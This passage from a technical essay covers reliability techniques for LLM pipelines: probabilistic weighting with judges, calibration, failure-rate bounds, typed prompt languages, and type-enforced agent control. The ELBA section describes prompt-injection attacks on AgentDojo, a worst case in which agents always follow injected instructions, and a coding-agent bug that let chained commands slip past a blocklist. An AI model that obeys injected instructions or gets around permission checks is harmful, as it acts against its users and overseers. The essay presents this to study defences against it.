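The checker raises the share of right answers from 30 per cent of all attempts to 66 per cent of those that pass. An attempt passes with probability 0.41, so all three attempts fail with probability $0.59^3$, or about 21 per cent. The user therefore receives the right answer 52 per cent of the time, a wrong answer 27 per cent and no answer 21 per cent.

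Raising the limit on attempts helps only up to a point. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a general formula for this. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one attempt is both right and accepted, and let $\sigma$ be the probability that it is accepted at all. With $N$ attempts, the probability of delivering a right answer is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\left(1 - (1 - \sigma)^N\right).$$

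As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the result approaches $\alpha/\sigma$, which is 0.66 here. Unlimited retries would eliminate runs without an answer, but about a third of the delivered answers would still be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that unit tests and model judges also pass incorrect solutions, so *resampling* of this kind can stop at a wrong answer, although its appeal is that a system can in principle regenerate solutions until one is correct.

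### How PPDL works

PPDL, the language that Mandel and colleagues introduced in 2026, makes this kind of weighting part of the programming language. It extends PDL, an existing prompt language that also checks the types of model outputs. A PPDL program has two special operations. A model call *samples* a text, and a `factor` statement adjusts the weight of the current run. In lightly simplified syntax, the example pipeline becomes:

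```
lastOf:
- model: ${ llm }                     # splitter
  input: ${ split_prompt(q) }
  parser: json
  def: s
- model: ${ llm }                     # first answerer
  input: ${ answer_prompt(s.s1) }
  def: a1
- model: ${ llm }                     # second answerer
  input: ${ answer_prompt(s.s2) }
  def: a2
- model: ${ llm }                     # combiner
  input: ${ combine_prompt(q, s.s1, a1, s.s2, a2) }
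  def: a
- factor: ${ judge(llm, q, a) }       # checker
- ${ a }
```

The explicit `input` lines keep the pipeline factored. By default, a PPDL call receives everything that came before it in the run, so without those lines the answerers would also receive the original question.

Each run carries a score that starts at zero, and every `factor` adds a number to it. The scores are logarithms, so adding scores multiplies weights. For a model acting as judge, PPDL reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "true" and "false" and adds

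$$\log \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{true}) + P(\text{false})}.$$

If the judge gives "true" nine times the probability of "false", the run's weight is multiplied by 0.9. Breaking a strict rule, such as one requiring a test to pass, adds minus infinity to the log of the weight, which makes the weight zero.

When run $i$ ends with output $v_i$ and score $\ell_i$, its weight is $w_i = e^{\ell_i}$. The program's meaning is the distribution

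$$\Pr(v) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, v_i = v} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

in the limit of infinitely many runs. Frequent outputs gain probability because they contribute more terms, and high-scoring outputs gain because their terms are larger. This is the *posterior distribution*, the distribution after the scores have been taken into account.

An actual system has to approximate the limit. PPDL offers three methods, each of which works with a fixed number of runs, called *particles*:

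- Majority voting gives every particle equal weight, so only the counts matter.
- *Importance sampling* completes every particle and then applies the formula above.
- *Sequential Monte Carlo* pauses the particles at each `factor`. It draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to their weights, resets the scores and continues. Promising runs get copied and poor ones usually disappear before they use up more calls.

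Weighting can succeed far more often than voting. In the earlier case, there were five particles and a judge that scored the right answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.2. A majority vote succeeds only if at least three particles are right, which happens 16 per cent of the time. Under importance sampling, one right particle outweighs four wrong ones (0.9 against 0.8), so picking the answer with the most weight succeeds whenever any particle is right, or 83 per cent of the time. In a real example from Mandel and colleagues, the task was to write a function for the centred hexagonal numbers. Three of five particles produced the same wrong formula, but the single correct program received 99.99 per cent of the weight.

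Unlike the original, the PPDL version of the example has no loop, because the inference method determines the number of runs, and the send tool is outside the program. PPDL's semantics assumes that external code has no side effects, because the system may run the program many times and discard most of the runs. If the program called the send tool, five particles could send the user five answers. The scaffold has to wait for the final distribution, then choose one answer and send it.

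Sequential Monte Carlo would help this pipeline little as written, because the only `factor` comes after the last compute-intensive call. A second `factor` after the splitter would let the system abandon bad splits before it runs the answerers and the combiner. But the judge would then have to evaluate each pair of subquestions without their answers.

### Gains, and a large loss

Mandel and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks with five particles each. Their aim was to show that one program can run under several inference methods, and they did not try to set records. These results, in per cent correct, show the range:

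| Model and benchmark | One run | Majority vote | Importance sampling | Sequential Monte Carlo | Any particle right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite4-small, GSM8k (school mathematics) | 83.8 | 90.4 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 96.1 |
| llama4-maverick, GSM8k | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| granite4-small, MBPP (basic Python) | 69.7 | 69.7 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 30.3 | 19.5 | 36.1 | 35.8 | 48.2 |
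| gpt-oss-20b, LiveCodeBench | 20.8 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 40.2 |

The strongest evidence for scoring comes from MBPP, where importance sampling gained almost 11 points and voting gained nothing. The MBPP program scored the plan, checked that the output contained a function, counted warnings from a tool that inspects code for errors, and had the model judge the final solution. No method could add much when a single run was already nearly as good as the best of five, as with llama4-maverick on GSM8k.

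In the last row, importance sampling did much worse than picking one of its five programs at random, which would have been right about 21 per cent of the time. Mandel and colleagues don't explain the loss. The scores can't be the whole cause, because majority voting ignores them and fell too. One possible cause is that runs with no extractable code return empty strings. These are identical, so their weights add up, whereas two working programs rarely match character for character.

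A case study in theorem proving gives a cleaner test because it doesn't depend on a model judge. An agent wrote proofs for 244 mathematics exercises in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks proofs mechanically. After each failed attempt, the agent received the errors and tried a repair. With a limit of a million tokens per exercise, it proved an average of 72.7 exercises with one particle, 87.7 with forty particles that ignored the scores, and 95 with forty particles and sequential Monte Carlo, which used the errors to direct the search. Two thirds of the improvement came from trying many proofs in parallel and one third from the scoring. Because Rocq checked every proof, a misleading score could waste tokens but not get a false proof accepted.

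### Programs within one call, and programs that models write

PPDL weights runs of several calls, while earlier work applied the same methods inside a single call. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) introduced LLaMPPL, a Python framework in which particles are unfinished texts. A program extends each text by a token or a word and then rescores it. It can sample the next word from the model or force a particular word. If it forces a word, it multiplies the text's weight by the probability that the model gave that word.

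The usual way to make generated text follow a rule is to block, at each step, every token that would break it, but this distorts the model's distribution. Suppose a model begins a sentence with "The" 90 per cent of the time and "In" 10 per cent, and the rule holds for 1 per cent of the continuations of "The" but half of those of "In". Token blocking still starts with "The" 90 per cent of the time, because some continuations of "The" are valid, and then forces the text into one of them. Conditioning on the rule gives "The" a weight of 0.009 and "In" a weight of 0.05, so 85 per cent of valid sentences should start with "In". *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this distortion with weights. On four tasks, including database queries and molecule design, its method let small open models outperform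 models more than eight times larger. The methods that came closest to the true posterior, the distribution conditioned on the rule, also performed best, which is good evidence that the posterior is worth approximating when the constraints are informative.

*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes DisCIPL, a system in which a large *planner* model, rather than a person, reads the task and writes a LLaMPPL program, including a function that checks the final text. Many copies of a small *follower* model then run the program. If it crashes, the planner gets the error message and tries again.

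In experiments with models from 2024, the follower alone (Llama-3.2-1B) satisfied constraints on sentence-writing tasks, such as an exact character count, 4 per cent of the time, and the planner alone (GPT-4o) did so 24 per cent of the time. Together they reached 87 per cent with importance sampling and 81 per cent with sequential Monte Carlo, compared with 95 per cent for the reasoning model o1. However, the combined system's sentences were less coherent, scoring between 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, compared with 9 for the follower alone.

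In one of the failures, a reasonable-looking program defined the wrong distribution. When a sentence had to include certain words, success fell as the number of particles rose above eight. The planner's program rescored the text after each word using a general prompt for fluent writing. The required words were improbable under that prompt, so resampling removed the particles that contained them. Adding particles brought the output closer to the distribution the program defined, which didn't match the task.

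*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) goes further and treats the code that a model generates as a probabilistic program itself.

### What a judge's score measures

PPDL gives each possible answer a percentage, such as 66 per cent for one and 34 per cent for another, but the calculation doesn't support reading an answer's percentage as the probability that it is correct.

Bayes' rule multiplies a *prior* by a *likelihood*. Here the prior would be the probability that an answer is correct before any evidence, and the likelihood would be the probability of seeing the evidence if the answer were correct. PPDL uses the frequency with which the model writes the answer as the prior, and the judge's score as the likelihood. But a model can write a common misconception 70 per cent of the time even though it is not 70 per cent likely to be true. And a judge asked whether an answer is correct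 gives something closer to a probability of correctness than to a likelihood. In the PPDL benchmarks, the same model writes and judges the answer, so the same error can enter the calculation twice.

The resulting posterior is relative to the judge. It describes which answers the pipeline would produce if it kept only those that this judge calls true, so a different judge gives a different posterior. If another judge scored the wrong answer in the earlier case at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the right answer's share would fall from 66 to 39 per cent with no change in the facts.

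Combining scores makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer adds the same judge a second time and it returns the same scores. The weights become 0.81 and 0.04, and the right answer's share rises from 66 to 90 per cent, although the second check added no information. Multiplying scores is justified only if each one adds independent evidence. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the factors need calibrating to give each an appropriate weight, and leave this to future work.

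A judge is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it assigns a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent are correct. Several studies, including *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025), have found that model judges are overconfident. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports the average gap between confidence and accuracy for judges that included two of the models in the PPDL experiments. When the judges stated their confidence in words on tasks with objectively correct answers, the gap was about 15 points for gpt-oss-20b and 16 for Llama Scout. A small probe trained on the judge's internal activations reduced the gap for Llama Scout to 7 points. The study didn't test the true-or-false token probabilities that PPDL uses, so those may be better or worse calibrated. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that designing a judge to return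 label probabilities doesn't by itself make it accurate or calibrated.

In Iyengar's data on 500 mathematics problems, a judge picked at random from a group of eight accepted 93.1 per cent of right answers but also 50.7 per cent of wrong ones. In the worked case, where the combiner is right 30 per cent of the time, those rates would make only 44 per cent of the passed answers right, instead of 66 per cent. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls raised both acceptance rates slightly but left overall success almost unchanged, because most of the judges accept many of the same wrong answers. Nine calls helped by up to 4.8 points on harder science questions, so whether extra checking is worthwhile has to be measured for each task.

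The measurement can also go out of date when the model being judged improves. Iyengar found that one programming benchmark's standard tests passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those written by GPT-4o.

### Estimating failure rates by running the system

Counting a pipeline's mistakes on questions with known answers is the most dependable method the distribution view offers. It doesn't rely on the pipeline's internal scores, and it works however complicated the pipeline is, because the statistics require only that the runs are independent draws from one distribution.

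Suppose 300 runs produce no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1 - p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$(1 - p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If the failure rate were above about 1 per cent, the 300 runs would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. The developers can therefore state, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is at most about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the bound after $n$ clean runs is $3/n$. Showing that a rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

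Repeated runs on the same question aren't independent tests. Running 30 questions ten times each also makes 300 runs, but if the pipeline always fails on 5 per cent of questions, there is a 21 per cent chance that the 30 include none of them, in which case repeating the 30 won't reveal the failures. Difficulty was similarly uneven in Iyengar's data, where Llama-3-8B solved competition problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96 per cent of them, but the model solved only 61 per cent because it almost never succeeded on 44 of the 128. Particles in a PPDL run aren't independent tests either. A run with five particles delivers one answer, so it counts once, and several particles may share the same early steps after resampling.

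The bound also depends on how reliably the grader detects failures. If the grader is a model that misses half of all wrong answers, like the judges in Iyengar's data, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2 per cent even after 300 runs with no reported failure.

A change in the inputs is a more basic problem, because a failure rate depends on the distribution of questions as well as the pipeline. Suppose a pipeline always fails on questions about drug interactions and only on those, and they make up one in a thousand test questions. The failure rate in testing is 0.1 per cent, and there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 runs will show no failures. If a hospital then adopts the system and drug interactions make up a fifth of its questions, the system fails 20 per cent of the time. The calculation from the test was correct, but only for the test's distribution of questions. Replacing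 the splitter causes the same problem inside a pipeline, because the answerers then receive subquestions from a new distribution. An attacker causes it deliberately by searching for inputs that make the pipeline fail.

If developers know how the frequency of each kind of question has changed, they can sometimes reuse old test results by weighting each one accordingly. This works only if the failure rate for each kind has stayed the same and the test included every kind that now occurs. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, study a similar problem with judges' scores. They prove that, without such assumptions, no method can guarantee calibrated scores in a new domain from labelled data in the old one and unlabelled data in the new. In their experiments, a standard correction fitted in one domain and applied in another had a harm rate of 34 per cent. A simple correction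 fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new domain reduced the rate to 9 per cent.

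## Pipelines as typed programs

A *type* declares what kind of value a function accepts or returns, and a *type checker* compares these declarations with the code before anything runs. If a pipeline passes, certain mistakes can't happen, whatever the question or the model's output. This guarantee is narrower than a measured failure rate, but a failure rate holds only for questions like those in the test.

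The best argument for treating model calls as ordinary typed functions is that developers can then apply decades of work on reliable software. They can put a call inside a loop, pass it to another function, or replace it with a dummy during testing. The type checker examines every path through the scaffold without calling the model. It needs no assumption about what the model maximises and no estimate of how often the model is right. Its results hold whatever text the model returns, because the types limit what the rest of the program can do with that text.

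Much can go wrong in a pipeline where one part connects to the next, and types are good at catching such faults. The four roles in the example could have these types:

```
splitter : Question -> (Subquestion, Subquestion)
answerer : Subquestion -> Subanswer
combiner : Question, (Subquestion, Subanswer),
           (Subquestion, Subanswer) -> Answer
checker  : Question, Answer -> Verdict
```

These are all text except `Verdict`, which is pass or fail. Giving each kind of text its own type still helps, because the type checker then rejects scaffold code that gives the original question to an answerer. If everything were a string, the type checker would accept that code and the pipeline would no longer be factored.

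### What types do in prompt languages

A model returns text whatever type the programmer declares, so a typed pipeline needs a way to connect the declared type to that text. In DSPy, a Python framework that Khattab and colleagues published in 2024, the programmer writes a signature such as `question, context -> answer`, and DSPy builds the prompt from it. DSPy can also tune the prompt against examples. The programmer still chooses how each call should work, for instance whether the model reasons before it answers.

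LMQL, which Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev introduced in 2023, uses declarations to control the output instead. Its programs mix Python-like scripting with elements of the database language SQL, and the programmer can specify which strings may fill a gap in the text. LMQL enforces this restriction by *constrained decoding*, the token blocking described in the previous section.

PDL, the language that PPDL extends, does this for structured data. *Representing Prompting Patterns with PDL* (Vaziri, Mandel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model call with the type `[{name: str, arguments: {topic: str}}]`, which requires the output to be a list of tool calls, each with a name and a topic. PDL checks the output against the type and also uses the type to constrain decoding. According to *AutoPDL* (2025), constrained decoding works only if the server that runs the model supports it.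 On other servers, PDL can detect malformed output but can't prevent it.

Malformed output was a serious problem in a case study by Vaziri and colleagues, in which an agent automated checks of computer systems against security rules. Small models often broke the required format when they had to write a thought and a tool call in one reply, so the developers used a separate model call for each. Some models also wrote `name` where the format required `tool_name`, and a custom parser corrected this. After the redesign, the share of runs in which the agent never called its tool fell from 22.4 to 2.4 per cent with GPT-4o. With the much smaller Granite 3.2 8B, it fell from 53.5 to 35.4 per cent and the success rate quadrupled. The redesign changed several things at once, so these gains can't all be attributed to types. Strict checking also has a drawback, since it would reject a reply that used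 `name` even though its meaning was clear.

In *IMPROMPT* (Wu, Yang and Murali, 2026), a type consists of a description in words, such as "a part-of-speech tag", and a rule for which strings are allowed. The description goes into the prompt, and the rule constrains decoding. The type checker also rejects some programs. For example, the condition of an `if` must be true or false, so a programmer can't use a free-text reply there without first converting it.

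Imprompt has two compilers. One turns the whole program into a single prompt and combines all the types into one rule for the output. Wu and colleagues prove that the output always obeys this rule. The other compiler runs the program step by step, with a separate constrained call wherever the program needs a typed reply.

They ran the single-prompt version with and without the constraints on three small models. Accuracy on questions about US tax law dropped sharply without the constraints. Results on short text-processing tasks were mixed. With Gemma2-9B, the constraints raised accuracy from 33 to 100 per cent on six classification tests but lowered it from 46 to 31 per cent on thirteen part-of-speech tests. The distortion caused by token blocking may be one reason for the loss.

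Imprompt also shows that types alone don't keep a pipeline factored. In the step-by-step version, every prompt is added to one history, and each later call receives all of it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking an answer in a fresh context would need an additional operation to reset the history. The example's answerers need the same operation. A language for factored cognition therefore has to define the context each call receives as well as what it returns.

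*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) questions whether prompts and programs should exchange typed values. Their system, Nightjar, lets a prompt directly read and change the variables of the surrounding Python program. They tested it on six requests about a small network of paper citations. Nightjar passed 83 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a hand-written version with typed inputs and outputs, but it took more than twice as long. The typed version made the model write out the entire network again to add a single citation. A better type, such as a list of citations to add, might have closed much of the gap in pass rates. Sharing variables also suits factored cognition poorly, because an answerer could then look up the original question.

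### Checking programs that a model writes

Types can do more when the model acts by writing code. *Language-Based Agent Control*, by Timothy Zhou, Loris D'Antoni and Nadia Polikarpova, presents ELBA, a system in which the model writes Haskell programs. Haskell's types record both the values a program returns and its *effects*, such as reading a file or sending a message.

The developer calls a function named `agent` with a prompt, a list of functions that the generated code may use, and an expected result type. The model writes a program, and the type checker compares it with the expected type. ELBA runs the program only if the whole program passes. Otherwise, it returns the error to the model, which tries again.

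The result type also limits what the program can do. If the type is `Int`, the program can calculate a whole number but can't access files or the network. Haskell marks every function that accesses them with the type `IO`, and any program that uses such a function gets the `IO` type too. An agent usually needs some of this access, so the developer defines a custom effect type that allows only selected operations.

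The main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies. Its developer wants every entry to come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. In slightly simplified form, the agent has three functions:

```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

The first returns identifiers of papers that match a search, the second fetches a paper's full entry, and the third adds an entry to the file. The `()` means the function returns no useful value. `Trusted` is an *abstract type*, so only the library can create its values. The agent's code can't turn a string into a `Trusted Bib`, so it can't add an invented entry. It also can't write to the file by another route, because Haskell's general `writeFile` function has the effect type `IO` and the agent's program must have the type `BibIO`.

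Within these limits the agent can compute freely. It can fetch twenty entries, sort them by year and keep the earliest. A conventional design could be just as safe if it offered the model a single tool that fetches an entry and adds it to the file, but the model would then have to read the entries one by one to find the earliest. An unrestricted code interpreter would allow sorting, but it would also let the agent write a made-up entry.

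Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with an ordinary web-search agent on 100 topics, using Sonnet 5 for both. The ordinary agent got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA made no such errors in 925. The ordinary agent wrote its citations from search results and memory, so the comparison is between two whole designs and doesn't isolate the effect of the types. ELBA's types guarantee that an entry comes from DBLP, but not that the paper is relevant.

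The generated code may call `agent` again. For example, it can run a search, put the first result into a new prompt and leave the next step to a second program. These nested calls give ELBA the loop that agents usually have. The inner program must have the same effect type as the outer one or a more restrictive type, so an agent can't gain permissions by delegating.

Many current agents instead apply permission rules to the text of a command. These rules are fragile because the same action can be written in many ways. In March 2026, a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caused it to check only the first of several chained commands against its list of forbidden commands. By contrast, ELBA's file library lets a program open a file only if the program holds a `Path` value for it. The program can get that value only by narrowing a `Path` that the developer supplied.

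### Why a model call doesn't break the guarantee

It may seem surprising that a guarantee about ordinary programs still holds when a language model writes part of the program during the run. Zhou and colleagues prove that it does. Let $L$ be the programming language, and let $\text{traces}(e)$ be the set of all sequences of tool calls with visible effects that program $e$ can produce. A *type system property* for a type $t$ is a property $P$ that every program of that type has:

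$$\vdash_L e : t \;\Longrightarrow\; P(\text{traces}(e)) \quad \text{for every program } e.$$

The left side means that the type checker for $L$ gives $e$ the type $t$. For `BibIO`, the property could be that the program writes only entries from DBLP. Let $L_{\text{agent}}$ be $L$ with the `agent` function added. The theorem is that every type system property of $L$ is also a type system property of $L_{\text{agent}}$.

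The proof replaces each `agent` call with an ordinary function in $L$. This function queries the model, type-checks the reply, and runs it if it passes. Otherwise it returns a failure value. The reply may contain further `agent` calls, so the proof replaces those as well. This process ends because there is a limit on how deeply calls can nest. The result is a program entirely in $L$ with the same type and traces as the original. The property holds for every program of that type in $L$, so it also holds for the original.

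The proof places almost no conditions on the model, which could be incompetent or hostile, but it does place conditions on everything else. The scaffold has to be in the same language as the generated code, and the system has to check every generated program before running it. The language must also enforce the guarantee. Standard Haskell has a few functions that bypass effect types, so the generated code has to stay within a restricted version called Safe Haskell. The library's own code must also be correct, because if a bug in `dblpFetchBib` wrapped an invented record as `Trusted`, every program that used the record would still pass the check.

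### A type for checked answers

The same technique can enforce the example pipeline's main rule, that the user never receives an answer the checker has not passed. In Haskell notation, the types become:

```
splitter   :: Question -> Model (Subquestion, Subquestion)
answerer   :: Subquestion -> Model Subanswer
combiner   :: Question -> (Subquestion, Subanswer)
              -> (Subquestion, Subanswer) -> Model Answer
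checker    :: Question -> Answer -> Model (Maybe CheckedAnswer)
send       :: CheckedAnswer -> Deliver ()
callModels :: Model a -> Deliver a
```

`Model` is an effect type that allows model calls and nothing else. `Deliver` also allows sending, and `callModels` lets a `Deliver` program run a `Model` program. `CheckedAnswer` is abstract, and only the checker's library code can create one. `Maybe` means that the checker returns either a checked answer or `Nothing`, which stands for a fail. The pipeline is then:

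```
attempt :: Question -> Model (Maybe CheckedAnswer)
attempt q = do
  (s1, s2) <- splitter q
  a1 <- answerer s1
  a2 <- answerer s2
  a  <- combiner q (s1, a1) (s2, a2)
  checker q a

run :: Int -> Question -> Deliver ()
run 0 q = return ()
run n q = do
  result <- callModels (attempt q)
  case result of
    Just ok -> send ok
    Nothing -> run (n - 1) q
```

The scaffold starts with `run 3 q`. Suppose a developer later decides that a doubtful answer is better than none and changes the code to send the combiner's text after the third failure. The type checker rejects that change because the text has type `Answer` and `send` requires a `CheckedAnswer`.

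The theorem implies that the rule would hold even if a model wrote the scaffold. A developer could give an agent these functions and ask for a program of type `Deliver ()`. The program might skip the splitter or ask fifty subquestions, but it couldn't send an unchecked answer. It could, however, make far more than three attempts to generate an answer that passed, because the limit of three is set in the code of `run` and isn't enforced by the types.

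The types leave other gaps. `CheckedAnswer` doesn't record which question the answer belongs to, so a scaffold that serves two users could send one of them the answer that the checker passed for the other. The program could also send the same checked answer twice. *Linear types*, which control how many times a program uses a value, could prevent the second send if the scaffold started with a single permission to send and used it up on the first. Zhou and colleagues mention linear types as a possible extension of ELBA. The types also don't ensure that the checker's library code interprets the model's reply correctly. If the code accepts any reply that contains the word "pass", "I can't pass this" produces a checked answer.

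### The cost of a strict policy

A type can also guarantee that a program goes through runtime checks. For one set of experiments, ELBA used LIO, an existing Haskell library that labels data with its source. When a program reads data from an untrusted source, the program's privileges drop to those of the source, and any later action that needs higher privileges causes an error. The type checker ensures that generated code can act only through LIO.

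Zhou and colleagues tested this on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes and how many *prompt injections* it resists. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in data the agent reads. The experiments used the benchmark's Slack tasks, which take place in a workplace messaging system and pair 21 user tasks with 5 attacks, for 105 combinations. The comparison system was CaMeL, in which a model writes the whole program before it reads any untrusted data.

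The policies blocked a lot of legitimate work. Without attacks, ELBA completed 64 of 84 tasks across four models with the policies off and 37 with them on. CaMeL fell from 61 to 20. ELBA probably lost fewer tasks because its agents can read some data before deciding what to do next, but its runs took about three times as long.

The benchmark's own attacks didn't show any security benefit, because both systems resisted all 105 in every configuration, even without policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case, in which any part of the agent that read an attacker's instruction was certain to follow it. Each figure below is a percentage of 735 runs of ELBA:

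| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 100 | 71.2 | 47.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 100 | 75.8 | 42.4 |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.5 | 100 | 75.9 | 46.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 100 | 67.2 | 40.0 |

This is good evidence that the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The benchmark's automatic scoring marked 29 of the runs with policies as successful attacks, but a manual review found that none of them broke the policy's security rules. The policies also prevented the agent from completing between a third and almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Such a strict policy can serve as a filter, where actions that pass go ahead and a person reviews the rest.

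The models had little trouble writing well-typed Haskell. They needed a retry about once in every eight runs and ran out of retries in only 7 of 2,688.

### A calculus of model calls and loops

ELBA takes its guarantees from Haskell. Liu instead defines a small language for agents, $\lambda_A$, and proves theorems about it directly. The language extends the *lambda calculus*, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions. It treats calls to models and tools as *oracle calls*, using their results without describing how they arise. A model call has the type $\mathbf{Str} \to \mathbf{Str}$ because it takes text and returns text.

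Loops have the form $\mathbf{fix}_n\, e$, where $e$ is the loop's body and $n$ is a limit. Two rules define them:

$$\mathbf{fix}_0\, e\, v = v, \qquad\quad \mathbf{fix}_n\, e\, v = e\, r\, v \quad \text{where } r = \mathbf{fix}_{n-1}\, e \text{ and } n \ge 1.$$

Under the first rule, a loop that has reached its limit returns its input unchanged. Under the second, the body receives the current input $v$ and a function $r$ that restarts the loop with a lower limit. Each use of the second rule is an *unfolding*. The language also has branches, memory and *guards*, which test a result and stop the program with a defined error if the test fails.

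Liu proves *type safety*, meaning that a well-typed program either produces a value of its declared type or stops at a guard. This is one of about forty proofs that Liu checked in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. The results assume temperature zero, and the Coq proofs treat every model or tool call as a function that always returns, so the theory does not cover timeouts. Liu also derived automatic checks from the calculus and ran them on 835 agent configurations from GitHub.

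With `attempt` now standing for the splitter, answerers and combiner, the example pipeline looks like this in lightly simplified notation:

```
fix_3 (λself. λq.
    let a = attempt(q) in
    case checker(q, a) of
        pass => send(a)
        fail => self(q))
```

After the third fail, `self(q)` is a loop with limit zero, so it returns `q`. This is harmless here because `send` is called inside the loop. If a developer moved `send` outside, so that the scaffold sent whatever the loop returned, the program would still be well typed, because questions and answers are both strings. But after three fails, the user would receive their own question as the answer.

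### Counting the calls in a loop

Liu also proves that the loop $\mathbf{fix}_n$ ends after at most $n$ unfoldings if every oracle call returns, and that its total cost is at most $n$ times the cost of the most expensive call. A bound like this would let a developer calculate the largest possible bill before running an agent.

However, the printed proofs rely on assumptions that the calculus doesn't enforce. The cost proof assumes at most one oracle call per unfolding. The example makes five model calls per attempt, so at one cent per call the theorem gives a maximum of 3 cents, but a run can cost 15. Even the standard agent loop breaks the assumption, because each step calls the model and then a tool. In the evaluation, Liu allows for two calls per step and predicts at most 40 calls for a 20-step agent, twice the theorem's maximum.

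The termination proof assumes that the body restarts the loop at most once per unfolding. The typing rules also allow a body that does so twice, such as $\lambda s.\, \lambda x.\, s\,(s\,x)$. If $U(n)$ is the number of unfoldings for such a body, then

$$U(0) = 0, \qquad U(n) = 1 + 2\,U(n-1), \qquad \text{so} \quad U(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

With a limit of 20, that is 1,048,575 unfoldings instead of 20. The loop still ends, because each restart lowers the limit by one, but $n$ limits how deeply the restarts nest, not their number. Liu lists termination among the results checked in Coq, but not the cost bound. The Coq proof may be sound as it stands, if its formal statement covers only termination or bounds only the depth of nesting.

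A repaired bound is easy to write. Suppose that each unfolding makes at most $k$ oracle calls, each costing at most $c$, and restarts the loop at most $b$ times. Then

$$\text{cost} \le c\,k\,(1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{\,n-1}).$$

For the example's model calls, $k = 5$, $b = 1$ and $n = 3$, so the formula gives the correct maximum of $15c$. The difference matters most for factored cognition, where restarting more than once is normal. A program that splits a question in two and applies itself to both halves has $b = 2$. With $b = 100$, $k = 1$ and $n = 3$, the formula gives 10,101 calls, the number of workers the two-level version of HCH needs.

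The calculus also helps somewhat with comparing pipelines. Liu proves that regrouping the stages in a sequence, or removing a stage that returns its input unchanged, makes no difference. These laws don't settle whether one long prompt is equivalent to two shorter ones, because splitting a prompt changes what the model receives. Liu leaves rules for merging neighbouring model calls to future work.

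### Well-typed answers that are false

In $\lambda_A$, all model calls have the same type, so the type checker accepts a pipeline that uses the checker in place of the splitter. Separate types such as `Question` and `Subquestion` catch that mistake, but they record only where a text came from. If the splitter copies the whole question into its first subquestion, the result still has type `Subquestion`, and the answerer receives the context the design was supposed to withhold.

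Converting text to a stricter type can also hide a problem. Most typed languages restrict which conversions, or *casts*, a programmer can make, but Imprompt allows a cast from any type to any other. Wu and colleagues give the example of asking a model what day of the week it is and casting the reply to true or false. The program is well typed, and constrained decoding ensures that the model produces one of the two words, but neither answers the question. Similarly, if the output of the example's checker must be pass or fail, a model that would have replied that it couldn't tell must still choose one. A third value, `unsure`, would keep that information, and the type checker could then require the scaffold to handle it.

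The tax-law experiment shows that a typed program can run successfully and still give the wrong answer. It used 276 cases, each with a set of facts and a yes-or-no question. When Imprompt ran the programs step by step, every run returned a result, but the three models answered only 51, 59 and 58 per cent of the cases correctly, and guessing would get about half right. Asking the models directly in plain English did slightly worse. These were small models, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes, but the type checker would still accept any it made, because "yes" and "no" have the same type.

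## Pipelines as event records: temporal logic and monitors

Types are awkward for expressing rules about the history of a run, such as "issue a refund only after an approval" or "never send the same answer twice." These rules concern the order of events, and a developer can state them directly over the trace.

This approach does not explain how the model works, and there is a strong case for leaving that out. A model inside a scaffold can change the outside world only through the calls that the scaffold runs for it, and the scaffold can record each call and refuse it before it takes effect. Like a type, a rule about calls holds whatever the model's goals are and however often it errs. It can also catch harm that no single call reveals, such as a payment to an account number that came from a stranger's email. The rule still works when the model changes. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM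 Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) tested customer-service agents on tasks that company policy forbade. With the policy in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly left 94 per cent of the tasks undone, but a weaker version of the model left only 45 per cent undone. When a separate program enforced the policy on each call, both models left 98 per cent undone.

### Formulas over a trace

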